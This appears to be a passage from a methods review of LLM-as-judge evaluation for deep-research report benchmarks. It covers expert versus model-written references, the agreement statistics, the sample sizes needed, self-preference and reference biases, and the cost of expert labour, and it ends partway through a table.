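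Some agreement figures count only identical rankings, which is a stricter test than agreement on pairs of reports. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), the judge and human experts ranked three reports in the same order 61.11 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random ordering. If there were no ties, they would have agreed on between 61 and 87 percent of pairs, because a ranking that isn't identical can still have two of its three pairs in the same order as the experts'. The researchers had also adjusted the judge's prompts to match expert scores for reports on the same 120 queries, which could make agreement higher than it would be on new queries.

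System-level correlations are even less comparable. *LifeSearch* (2026) covered 210 reports, but its Spearman correlation of 0.89 between rubric-based scores and human rankings was calculated across only seven systems. The two rankings differed only in the last three places.

The highest figure comes from a much easier test. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators reviewed an LLM judge's scores for ten reports on DeepResearch Bench tasks. They read each report, its reference, and the judge's score and reasoning for each criterion, and marked 97.5 percent of the scores as reasonable. RACE's 71.33 percent came from the same benchmark, but in that test the experts scored the reports independently. Someone who would have given a report 6 out of 10 may still accept a well-argued 7, and a one-point difference is often enough to change which of two reports wins.

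## How much experts differ, as authors of references and as raters

Experts choose different material when they write references, so each reference reflects its author's selection as well as their knowledge. Experts also often disagree about which report is better, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a judge's agreement with them. Both kinds of variation can hide a difference between model-written and expert-written references, or make one appear where none exists. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in agreement would take about 470 pairs of reports under favourable assumptions, and probably many more.

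### One expert report covers about half of the questions

The best evidence on expert authors comes from *RubricAtlas*, the study of Chinese financial reports. Its researchers grouped the reports by industry and kind of research question, with a median of 30 reports per type. An LLM listed the questions each report addressed and matched them across reports. For oil and gas producers, for example, 14 of 21 reports examined which capabilities give the company an advantage over its peers and whether that advantage can last. The full standard contains 921 such questions, each split into yes-or-no checks for an LLM judge.

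For the median type of report, a single report covered 54 percent of the questions on average. Coverage was 73 percent for reports on individual companies and 33 percent for retrospective reviews. It rose only modestly with length, from 50 percent for the shortest third of reports to 63 percent for the longest third.

These figures overstate how much experts disagree, because the reports within a type cover different companies or policies, and a question that matters for one may be irrelevant to another. Two analysts writing about the same company would probably overlap more.

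The researchers then tested what happens if a benchmark relies on one expert report per task. Ten agents wrote reports on the same 98 tasks, each based on the topic of one expert report. The judge checked the agents' reports against the full standard. The researchers used the same verdicts to recalculate the scores, counting only the questions that the task's source report had addressed. They also recalculated the scores with random sets of questions, to see how much of the change came from having fewer questions.

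| Questions used for scoring | Average change in score (out of 100) | Kendall correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the task's source report | +10.5 | 0.60 |
| Random questions, same number | +1.2 | 0.81 |
| Random questions, same number and same mix of common and rarer ones | +5.6 | 0.74 |

About half of the 10.5-point rise occurs because a single report contains more of the common questions, which agents do better on. The rest may occur because each task was based on its source report, so the request prompts agents to do the analyses in that report.

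A correlation of 0.60 means that 36 of the 45 pairs of agents stayed in the same order. The effect on the ranking is less certain than the effect on the scores. The source reports raised scores more than any of the 200 random sets with the same mix did, but at least one in twenty of those sets gave a ranking correlation below 0.60. Five of the ten agents also had full scores within 1.5 points of one another, so small changes could reorder them.

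Using several reports made the results much more stable. When the researchers drew one report per type at random, the correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.69, and the top agent changed in 24 percent of draws. With three reports per type, the correlation was 0.79 and the top agent never changed. With ten, the correlation was 0.95. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a larger selection includes more of the reports behind the full ranking. In a fairer test, the researchers split the reports into two halves and built a set of questions from each. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 and always had the same agent in first place.

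### What the financial reports leave open

*RubricAtlas* shows that the choice of expert report affects scores, but it doesn't show which choice agrees best with experts. Nobody outside the project rated the agents' reports. The only human check was by the first author, a finance graduate student, who made 300 of the judge's yes-or-no decisions without seeing its answers. The two agreed on 74.3 percent. The sample deliberately included many items on which two LLM judges had disagreed, so agreement on typical items may be higher. The check didn't test whether the judge could assess the quality of whole reports.

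The full standard is not necessarily better than a single good report. It records how often analysts ask a question, but a common question may be routine, and an experienced reader might care most about an analysis that few of the source reports attempted. When the researchers counted only the questions that most reports of a type addressed, GLM-5.3 came first instead of Claude Opus 5.5, and the correlation with the full ranking was again 0.60.

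The experiment also removed questions from a finished standard rather than building a new rubric from each report. Building new rubrics could add further variation, because the model extracting the criteria might word them differently each time. The experiment included no model-written reports, so it can't show whether replacing an expert with a model would change the ranking more than replacing one expert with another.

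A reference that appears to combine several people's work may come from only one of them. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) kept a system's output fixed and changed the human reference, so any change in the score came from the reference. On 94.9 percent of the prompts it audited, the published reference was identical to one of two annotators' versions. The benchmark's default rule usually kept the first annotator's version unless someone had intervened to settle a disagreement.

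### Experts' citation lists

Experts also differ from a model on which sources are worth citing. *DeepScholar-Bench* starts from the sources a paper's authors cited to decide what an agent should have found. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) questioned whether such lists should be used this way.

One study compared the citations in each of 250 computer science papers with AI rankings of suggested works, cut to the same length. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, read the full paper and the title and abstract of each cited or suggested work, then graded how relevant the work was to the paper's topic. It rated 51.4 percent of the human citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86.0 and 87.8 percent for the two best AI rankings.

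No person checked the judge's grades, and the design favours the AI rankings. The AI ranked candidates by comparing the full paper with each candidate's title and abstract, the same information the judge had. Human authors cite works for reasons that an abstract may not reveal. Sahu and colleagues list several legitimate ones, such as crediting a standard algorithm or a piece of software.

They also found that the human authors were about 2.5 times as likely as the best AI rankings to cite their own or their direct collaborators' work. This doesn't explain the low grades, because these works made up only 5.1 percent of the human citations, and the judge gave them an average of 56.1 out of 100, slightly more than the 50.9 it gave to works by the most distant authors.

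The study is stronger evidence that the lists differ than that the AI's list is better, because an LLM judge's opinion can't establish that experts would prefer the AI's selection. Even in the ranking that best matched the human lists, the authors had cited only about three of the first 20 papers. An agent whose sources are compared with one author's citations could therefore score badly while citing papers that another reader would find relevant.

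### Experts ranked human-written rubrics last

Hwang and colleagues gave five specialists five computer science questions each and asked them to rank three rubrics per question. People had written one rubric for an earlier benchmark. A language model had written another from its own knowledge, using the method from DeepResearch Bench. Claude Opus 4 had made the third by pooling points into a single list.

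Each type of rubric took part in 50 comparisons. The pooled rubrics won 70 percent, the model's own rubrics 40 percent and the human-written ones 28 percent. The pooled rubrics' lead over the human-written ones was statistically significant. The model's own rubrics won only six more comparisons than the human-written ones, which could be due to chance.

This is an unusually direct comparison, and it goes against the assumption that experts always write better criteria. But the instructions defined quality as coverage of important content, comprehensiveness and usability, which favors a list assembled from many sources. One person's rubric could easily be shorter, just as one financial report covers only part of the standard in *RubricAtlas*. Hwang and colleagues also did not score the same reports with all three rubrics and compare the results with the experts' preferences. A rubric that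 looks complete could still give equal credit to important and trivial points.

### How often experts agree when they rate reports

Agreement between human raters varies widely across studies. It was 55.0 percent in the main experiment by Hwang and colleagues, 68.44 percent in DeepResearch Bench and, according to the Hwang survey of earlier work, 84 percent in ResearchQA. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on the overall usefulness of literature reviews 86.1 percent of the time.

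How often experts agree depends partly on which systems they compare. In the data from Hwang and colleagues, two experts agreed on 55.3 percent of pairs from the two strongest systems, but on 73.1 percent when one system was strong and the other weak. Agreement also depends on what each expert values. Some experts' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of a report's relevance and coverage, while others cared more about how well the citations supported its claims. Adding raters reduces random errors, but if the raters have different standards, an average of their views may not represent any of them.

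The same researchers also tested whether deeper expertise changes how well a judge matches an expert. "Near-experts" chose existing questions within or close to their fields. "Deep experts" wrote new questions on topics they knew in depth, usually from their own research, and then rated the reports.

| | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and questions | 4 experts, 20 questions | 5 experts, 25 questions |
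| Pairs of reports | 60 | 75 |
| Judge's agreement with overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Kendall correlation on single reports | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Judge's agreement when experts rated relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can replace a near-expert but can't yet reproduce a deep expert's assessment. If so, references written by deep experts could be particularly useful, because they might supply what the judge lacks.

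The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Overall agreement was 39 of 60 pairs (65 percent) against 43 of 75 (57 percent), and even if all the pairs were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about −9 to 24 points. The two groups also rated different questions, the second group included an additional expert, and one of the six report-writing systems was replaced. On relevance, the judge agreed better with the deep experts.

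### Many disagreements were matters of opinion

In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues returned to 20 reports with large disagreements, ten from each group. They showed the experts 151 passages where expert and judge had disagreed about relevance, with the judge's reasoning when available. Experts could keep their original answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective.

Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own answer only about 15 to 17 percent of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. So for most of these passages, the expert would not insist that the judge's answer was wrong.

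Seeing the judge's reasoning may have influenced the experts. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, annotators also saw the judge's reasoning, and they accepted almost all of its scores. People who know a topic less well may be especially likely to defer to a confident explanation. The p-value reported for the difference between the groups (0.004) also assumes that the 151 passages are independent, although they came from only 20 reports and a handful of experts.

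The judge's Kendall correlation with the experts was 0.25 for single reports and 0.40 for systems. When the experts agreed with each other, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.60. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using overall preferences to compare systems, but not to check single reports or individual criteria.

They recommend testing a criterion by asking experts about it directly. The judge's coverage scores matched near-experts' overall preferences on only 25.0 percent of pairs, but matched their ratings of coverage on 58.3 percent. A study of references would benefit from asking experts about both their overall preferences and specific criteria. Otherwise, a reference that helped the judge notice missing content might seem useless because the experts cared more about citations.

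### What it means for a judge to exceed human-human agreement

An LLM judge can agree with a panel of experts more than the experts agree with one another, without being a better rater than any of them. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rating one quality of the replies agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.40, while two LLM judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. The researchers warn against concluding from this that the judges are better than the experts.

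The same thing can happen when a judge is compared with single experts. Hwang and colleagues report that, when comparing their strong and weak systems, the judge agreed with experts 83.7 percent of the time and experts agreed with each other 73.1 percent of the time. Suppose each expert independently preferred the strong system's report 84 percent of the time, with no ties. Two experts would then agree on 73 percent of pairs ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2$), and a judge that always chose the strong system, without reading either report, would agree with an expert on 84 percent. Both figures are almost exactly those reported. The judge could therefore have got this result without recognising any of the cases where the weaker system did better, although the figures don't prove that it ignored the reports.

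*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes another way an overall figure can mislead. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with five human labels per item and Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

| Items | Between humans | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|
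| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| People disagreed most (16% of items) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems as reliable as the people, but it did better than them only where their labels were inconsistent, and did worse where they all agreed. A judge that answers at random can seem reliable on disputed items, because when two people disagree, a third answer can't agree with them any less than they agree with each other.

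The table is somewhat unfair to the judge, because the 1.00 comes from selecting the items on which everyone agreed. A sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them. It still makes sense to report the judge's results separately for clear and disputed cases, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. In the main experiment by Hwang and colleagues, the judge matched 62.4 percent of preferences where the experts agreed, compared with 51.6 percent overall. Disagreement among experts therefore can't explain all of the judge's errors.

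A comparison of references is easier to interpret because it doesn't require the judge to outperform anyone. But noisy verdicts make a difference between the references harder to detect, so the study needs more reports.

### How many pairs a comparison of references needs

Suppose the same judge compares the same pairs of reports twice, once with an expert-written reference and once with a model-written one, and a verdict is correct if it matches the experts'. Only the pairs that the judge gets right with one reference and wrong with the other provide evidence about which reference is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains for a similar test.

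Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the sample size. In a slightly simplified form it is

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\, p}{\delta^2},$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs on which correctness changes and $\delta$ is the true difference in agreement. The values $z_{0.975} = 1.960$ and $z_{0.80} = 0.842$ come from the normal distribution. They correspond to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and to 80 percent power, which means that the study would detect the difference in 80 percent of repetitions.

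Assume that correctness changes on 15 percent of pairs and that the better reference raises agreement by 5 points. It then corrects the judge on 10 percent of pairs and misleads it on 5 percent. The formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{2.802^2 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 471.$$

The study needs about 470 independent pairs. The 15 percent is an assumption, since the experiments on references don't report how many verdicts changed. The next table shows how the required number of pairs changes when we vary this and other assumptions one at a time.

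| Assumption | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 470 |
| True difference of 2.5 points | 1,880 |
| Correctness changes on 30% of pairs | 940 |
| Six related pairs per task, with a correlation of 0.2 | 940 |
| 5 points measured against the truth, one expert per pair | 1,310 |
| 5 points measured against the truth, majority of three experts | 750 |
| Different pairs for each reference | 1,250 for each |

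The last row is for a hypothetical judge that is right on 75 percent of pairs with one reference and 70 percent with the other. Testing both references on the same pairs is far more efficient than testing each on different pairs, because hard and easy pairs then affect both results equally.

In the rows about experts, the 5 points are a difference in how often the judge picks the truly better report. Suppose each expert identifies that report 80 percent of the time, which would fit the human-human agreement in DeepResearch Bench. When a better reference corrects the judge's verdict, the expert agrees with the correction 80 percent of the time and disagrees 20 percent of the time. The measured difference is therefore $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ of the true one, or 3 points.

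With a majority of three experts it shrinks only to about 4 points, so the study needs fewer pairs but more ratings in total, about 2,250 compared with 1,310. If experts' time is the main constraint, it's more efficient to have one expert rate each of many pairs and a second expert rate some of them to measure disagreement.

### Pairs from the same task count for less

The six pairs from a task with four reports share those reports and the same reference. If an expert-written reference contains a serious mistake, it can mislead the judge on all six. With $m$ pairs per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between the effects on pairs from the same task, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of

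$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With six pairs per task and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so the study needs about 940 pairs from 157 tasks. If the reference affected all six pairs identically, the correlation would be 1 and the six would count as one, so the study would need about 470 tasks.

No published figure gives this correlation for research reports, but it can be large elsewhere. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which repeated each coding task 13 times, the factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, where the maximum possible was 13. Related items can make models harder to tell apart even in very large benchmarks. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for a benchmark of 12,032 questions to resolve reliably, and that six were too small after allowing for similarities between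 questions on the same subject.

A study with more tasks also needs more references, preferably by more authors. If one expert wrote all the references, the study would measure that expert's strengths and habits. Adding pairs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether another expert would have done as well.

### How little 80 pairs can settle

Wu and colleagues collected 80 human preferences. Their method agreed with 86.25 percent of them, and a plain comparison of the full reports agreed with 83.75 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 points, so it is unclear whether their method is better.

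The width of that interval suggests that only about six or eight pairs switched between correct and incorrect. If the true difference were the observed 2.5 points, a study would need about 1,000 independent pairs to detect it with 80 percent power. Even the 7.5-point lead over OpenRS, a method that writes new criteria for each pair, is uncertain, with an interval from −2.5 to 16.25. The sample is large enough to detect only very large differences, such as the 22.5-point lead over the methods from the tasks' original benchmarks.

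A comparison of references on 80 pairs would have the same problem. Under the assumptions of the basic case, it would detect a true 5-point difference only about 20 percent of the time. With the 300 pairs in DeepResearch Bench, it would detect that difference about 62 percent of the time if the pairs were independent, which they are not.

Wu and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks, keeping each task's two pairs together. The intervals therefore account for the choice of tasks and the relation between the pairs, but not for the choice of rater. A second reviewer with different priorities could have favoured the other method.

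## How the author of a reference can bias the scores

A reference can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the candidate's quality. It may resemble one candidate more than another, contain errors or gaps, carry a label that changes how much the judge trusts it, or be out of date. Shared style is mainly a risk with model-written references, but expert-written references can have all the other problems. Most controlled experiments on these effects used short answers. For full reports, the best evidence is a re-scoring of DeepResearch Bench, which suggests Gemini did not come first merely because a Gemini judge favoured it.

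### Gemini as author, judge and winner

In the original DeepResearch Bench results, Gemini's agent scored 1.9 points higher than OpenAI's. Gemini models also wrote the references and judged the reports. Du and colleagues don't list this overlap among the benchmark's limitations. They tested three other judges against human experts but published no agent scores from those judges.

The overlap is a confound. Gemini may have led because the judge favoured text from its own model family (self-preference) or because Gemini's reports were better, and the results can't separate these explanations. Gemini's reports did average 111 citations that led to a page supporting the claim, compared with 41 for OpenAI's.

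The human study also somewhat supports the second explanation. Across the four agents, the judge's average scores correlated at 0.995 with the experts'. If the experts had rated OpenAI level with Gemini or higher, the correlation could not have exceeded 0.981. This assumes the study used the four agents in the main results, and that the gaps between them were similar on its 50 Chinese tasks. But if Gemini led OpenAI by less than about 0.9 points on those tasks, the experts could have preferred OpenAI. The judge could also have exaggerated a real difference.

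A small amount of self-preference could produce a lead of this size. Suppose all reports deserve a total of 7 out of 10, but the judge adds half a mark to anything by Gemini. RACE, which divides the candidate's total by the sum of both totals, then gives these scores:

| Author of the reference | Gemini's score | OpenAI's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50.0 | 48.3 | 1.7 |
| Someone else | 51.7 | 50.0 | 1.7 |

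Replacing Gemini's references with an expert's would raise both scores but leave the gap unchanged, so testing for self-preference requires changing the judge. Changing the references tests whether the judge scores a candidate higher for resembling the reference.

### A judge from another company

The benchmark's official leaderboard now has a version that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge but still uses Gemini's references. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reproduces this version as it stood on 14 September 2026.

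| Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 48.88 | 49.98 |
| OpenAI | 46.98 | 47.84 |
| Perplexity | 42.25 | 43.05 |
| Grok | 40.24 | 41.22 |

Switching the judge from Gemini to OpenAI's model slightly increased Gemini's lead over OpenAI, from 1.90 to 2.14 points. OpenAI also lost its narrow lead on instruction-following, the only dimension where it had outscored Gemini. Self-preference by the judges would have had the opposite effect. This comparison assumes that the leaderboard entries are the original 2025 reports, as their names suggest.

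Other studies of Gemini judges have mixed results. *Caesar* (2026) used three judges to score agents' full answers. The Gemini judge scored its own family 1.35 points higher than the other judges did, and the Claude judge scored its own family 0.98 points higher. But in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), 140 Gemini reports averaged 36.76 with a Gemini judge and 37.06 with GPT-5.2. That comparison included only Gemini reports, so it can't show whether either judge would favour them over a competitor's. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, a Gemini judge rated the models' replies more harshly than DeepSeek V3 did.

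Judges can give similar average scores but differ widely on individual reports. Wu and colleagues compared other judges' scores for 80 reports with GPT-5.5's. The 95 percent interval for agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 to 0.97 for DeepSeek and 0.54 to 0.79 for Gemini. So Gemini and GPT-5.5 may have disagreed about many of the reports, even though the leaderboard's four agents stayed in the same order.

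### Resemblance to the reference

Gemini's agent could still benefit from references written by the same product. If the candidate and the reference have similar sections and topics, the judge will find fewer omissions to penalise. *HREF* found that models' answers resemble one another more than they resemble human writing, so a model-written reference might also favour AI agents in general.

References can change a judge's preferences. In *JudgeLM* (2023), GPT-4 gave most samples different scores and verdicts when it had a reference than when it didn't. *JudgeLM* presents this as an advantage, because users can adjust a judge's preferences by changing the reference.

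Results conflict when the references weren't written by Gemini. On DeepConsult, where OpenAI's reports are the references, Gemini's agent won far more comparisons than it lost, so its success doesn't depend on Gemini-written references. On DeepResearch Bench II, where the criteria come from expert-written articles, GPT-5.5 gave OpenAI's agent 43.00 and the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent 39.98. With the same judge, the Gemini agent scored higher than OpenAI's on the original DeepResearch Bench.

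Bias from Gemini-written references could explain the reversal, but the two benchmarks also have different tasks and scoring methods. Gemini still led OpenAI on analysis in DeepResearch Bench II, by 49.11 to 46.37. The LongCat team also tested a newer Gemini agent, which came last of four on both benchmarks, so any advantage from sharing a model family with the reference's author was too small to lift it out of last place.

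To measure the advantage, researchers would have to score the same reports against references written by Gemini, other companies' agents and experts. If resembling the reference raises a report's score, Gemini's lead should shrink when another author writes the reference, even if the judge stays the same.

Bias in the references can also spread to other research. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models rank research reports, and some of the rankings it treats as correct come from RACE with its Gemini judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall average, 78.9 percent, about one point ahead of two Qwen models. It may not have led because it is from the same family as the judge, since GPT-4.1 did best on pairs of reports, other rankings came from a benchmark with expert-designed criteria, and human reviewers removed cases where they completely disagreed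 with the automatic ranking. But anyone who uses this test to choose a judge may end up with one that shares RACE's preferences.

### Omissions and shared mistakes

A candidate can lose marks because it omits something in the reference or adds something the reference lacks. Which one happens depends partly on how the judge compares the two texts. Zhang (2026) tested this on short answers in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. For each of 200 questions, Zhang gave judges an answer that contained only half of the points in the reference, and counted it as only partly supported even if every claim in it was true.

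The table shows how often the judges recognised these answers as incomplete.

| Text that the judge splits into claims | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Neither, only an overall rubric | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Both | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| Reference | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

A judge that looks for each of the reference's claims in the candidate will catch most omissions, and it won't penalise extra material because it only checks for what is in the reference. But this makes everything the reference's author chose to include a requirement. Checking each of the candidate's claims against the reference instead tends to miss omissions, and may mark true additions as unsupported. Zhang's prompt for this second method also didn't mention completeness, which may partly explain the method's low figures in the table.

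Judges that are strict about omissions don't necessarily agree with humans. Zhang's hand labels for 60 of the answers were more lenient than the original labels. Judges that split the candidate into claims agreed with Zhang's labels slightly more often than judges with an overall rubric did. Judges that split the reference called most of a separate set of model-written answers incomplete, although those answers were meant to be complete.

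Competent authors include different material in a report, so a strict judge can penalise an agent for a reasonable selection, whether an expert or a model wrote the reference.

Mistakes in a reference may affect candidates less evenly when a model wrote it. An agent from the same model family as the reference writer may search in a similar way, trust the same poor source and make the same mistake. The judge could then reward that agent for agreeing with the reference and penalise another agent for being right. An expert's mistake is less likely to match one agent's, so it should affect the ranking less. No study cited here measures how often agents share mistakes with reference reports.

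### When the judge overrides the reference

A judge may also reject a reference that conflicts with the answer it would otherwise give. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or someone who had never played football. The judge was supposed to accept an answer only if it matched the reference, even when the reference was wrong.

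Thirteen judges graded answers to questions from four datasets. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of them lost on science questions, where the effect was generally largest.

| Judge | Unrelated wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
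| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent with unrelated references. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50 percent, and one that ignored the reference and relied only on its correct knowledge would score zero. The most common error was rejecting an answer even though it matched the wrong reference.

Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on unrelated references from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that making models larger doesn't solve the problem. Still, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did much better than the ordinary one, so many recent judges may be less affected.

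If a model-written reference contains an obvious falsehood, a judge that ignores the falsehood will agree better with experts. But a judge might also ignore an expert-written reference where it corrects a common misconception, and such corrections are one of the main reasons to pay an expert.

The experiment suggests that this danger is smaller than the table implies. When a judge's own answer differed from the correct reference, Lee and colleagues found that judges were about as accurate when given the correct reference as when given their own answer as the reference. The judges apparently used the correct reference despite the disagreement, perhaps because they had not been confident in their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o judged well with a human-written reference, even on questions it had answered wrongly.

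Judges were also more willing to follow references about facts that change quickly. This is encouraging for research reports, because Liu and colleagues found that judges without references struggled with reports that required up-to-date information. But RACE doesn't tell its judge that the reference is correct, so that judge may be less likely to follow an expert's reference than the judges in these experiments were.

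### Labels on the reference

The prompt can affect how much the judge relies on a reference. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that attach a score to a reference answer. They began after noticing that one sample answer labelled with a score of 4 changed a judge's scores for unrelated answers from a financial assistant.

Five judges scored answers from two datasets on a scale of 1 to 5, first without a reference and then with one labelled as deserving a 5. Adding the reference changed between 35 and 49 percent of the scores. GPT-4o changed about 46 percent of its scores on each dataset, compared with 16 to 25 percent when the only change was to reorder the scoring guide or replace the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals.

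These figures don't isolate the effect of the label, because the judge received the reference and its label together. Many scores may have changed because the reference contained useful information, and some of those changes may have been improvements.

Li and colleagues also produced references for scores of 1 to 4. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing an answer to fit each score and checking the other's work. But these references differ in content as well as in score, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the score either. A cleaner test would change only the score attached to the same text.

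The judge may rely more on a reference described in the prompt as an expert's work than on an equally good one described as a model's. A comparison of expert-written and model-written references should therefore describe both in the same words. In a separate test, researchers could swap the "expert" and "model" labels to find out how much of any difference in scores comes from the label.

### What a score above 50 means

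LongCat-DeepResearch, an agent by the Chinese company Meituan, scored 55.25 on DeepResearch Bench in September 2026. This means that the judge, GPT-5.5, gave the agent's reports about 23 percent more marks than the references, which Gemini had written in April 2025. The score doesn't show that the agent's reports were better than an expert's, or that experts would prefer them to Gemini's.

Ten of the 14 entries on the September leaderboard scored above 50, meaning they surpassed the reference. RACE can still separate the entries because it measures how far each one is above or below the reference, although its formula compresses high scores.

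The upper limit on the marks could be a bigger problem. If the references average 8, LongCat's reports average about 9.9 out of 10, and the judge has almost no room to give a better agent a higher mark. If the references average 6, LongCat's reports average 7.4. The published scores fit both cases, so a benchmark should also publish the totals used to calculate them.

The old references are still competitive in some respects. The judge gave LongCat's reports 49.96 on readability, rating them slightly less readable than Gemini's from 2025.

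An outdated reference distorts the scores more when a benchmark counts only wins and losses. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on 750 short tasks, using each model in turn as the opponent for all the others. It then compared each resulting ranking with one based on every possible pairing. The Kendall correlation was 0.957 when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength, but only 0.818 with the strongest model, o3, and 0.827 with the weak Llama 4 Maverick.

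When o3 was the opponent, it beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 tasks, so those tasks gave no information about which of the others was better. Recording the size of each win reduced the number of tasks needed to detect a small difference only moderately, from 1,143 to 930.

The evidence against weak references is less clear when the ranking comes from human votes. With Llama 4 Maverick as the reference, the correlation with those votes was 0.448, close to the average of 0.480, while with o3 it was only 0.324. A reference that is too strong may therefore be worse than one that candidates have surpassed, at least for short answers.

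### Expert-written references go out of date too

References also go out of date. LongCat's agent could search the web in 2026, 17 months after the references were written. If a candidate reports a new market figure or court decision, the judge may reward the newer information or may mark it as an error because it differs from the reference.

Expert-written references can also go out of date. DeepResearch Bench II requires reports to match the numbers in its criteria explicitly, so an agent could fail a criterion by giving a newer, revised figure. Some of its tasks reduce the problem by setting a cut-off date. One is to review portfolio management methods up to April 2024, so a reference from that time should stay valid much longer.

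Updating the references also makes scores from different years harder to compare. If reports of LongCat's quality replaced the current references, LongCat's score would fall from 55.25 to about 50, and a report as good as the old references would score about 45 instead of 50. To keep scores comparable, the benchmark's maintainers would have to re-score earlier reports against the new references, and those reports would lose marks for lacking information that did not exist when the agents wrote them.

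## What expert-written references cost, and the cheaper mixtures

Three benchmarks for research reports took between about 3 and 28 hours of human work per task, spent on the tasks and grading criteria rather than on reference reports. Several teams have combined expert and model work to save labour. Most of their evidence shows that model judges apply criteria much as people do, but this is weaker than evidence that the scores match experts' preferences. A judge also can't replace most expert ratings, because researchers who use some ratings to correct its errors will probably still need well over half of the ratings they would need without it.

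### What the reported hours bought

DeepResearch Bench II needed over 400 hours of expert review. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) reports over 1,500 hours of human labour, and *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,800.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Hours per task | Main human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | about 3 | Reviewing criteria that a model extracted from expert-written articles |
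| LiveResearchBench | 100 | about 15 | Writing tasks and checking criteria that GPT-5 drafted |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | about 28 | Writing and reviewing tasks and criteria from scratch |

DeepResearch Bench II looks quick to build partly because its 400 hours exclude writing the source articles, which already existed. Its experts spent about two and a half minutes per criterion. ResearchRubrics took a little over an hour per criterion, although that includes writing the tasks.

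In ResearchRubrics, one person drafted a task and its criteria, a second sent them back for revision until satisfied, and a third made final changes. Sharma and colleagues use "experts" to mean people with a strong science or engineering background who are skilled at designing tasks. These people knew the topics they worked on but weren't necessarily specialists in them. Specialists' time might cost more.

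The extra hours produced criteria that go beyond the wording of the task. About 39 percent of the criteria in ResearchRubrics cover points that a well-informed reader would expect but the task doesn't ask for, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Leaving out such points accounted for almost half of the agents' failures on an average task. A model that drafts criteria by breaking down the task's wording would probably miss many of these points.

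Despite the hours of expert work, the judges didn't agree especially closely with people. When each criterion was either met or not met, their macro-F1 against human labels was 0.72 to 0.76. The judge in *DRBench Pro* agreed more closely with people on model-written criteria, but it was a different judge, and a criterion that checks for one fact is easier to apply than one about reasoning.

### Ways to spend 300 expert hours

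Suppose a team has 300 expert hours and an expert needs 10 hours to research and write a reference report. The 10 hours is a guess, because none of the three benchmarks involved that work. The other rates in the table come from those benchmarks and from DeepResearch Bench, where an expert took 1.5 hours to rate four reports on a task.

| Purchase | Amount | What the team learns | What it still doesn't know |
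|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written references | 30 reports | How scores change when an expert replaces a model as author | Whether the new scores are more accurate |
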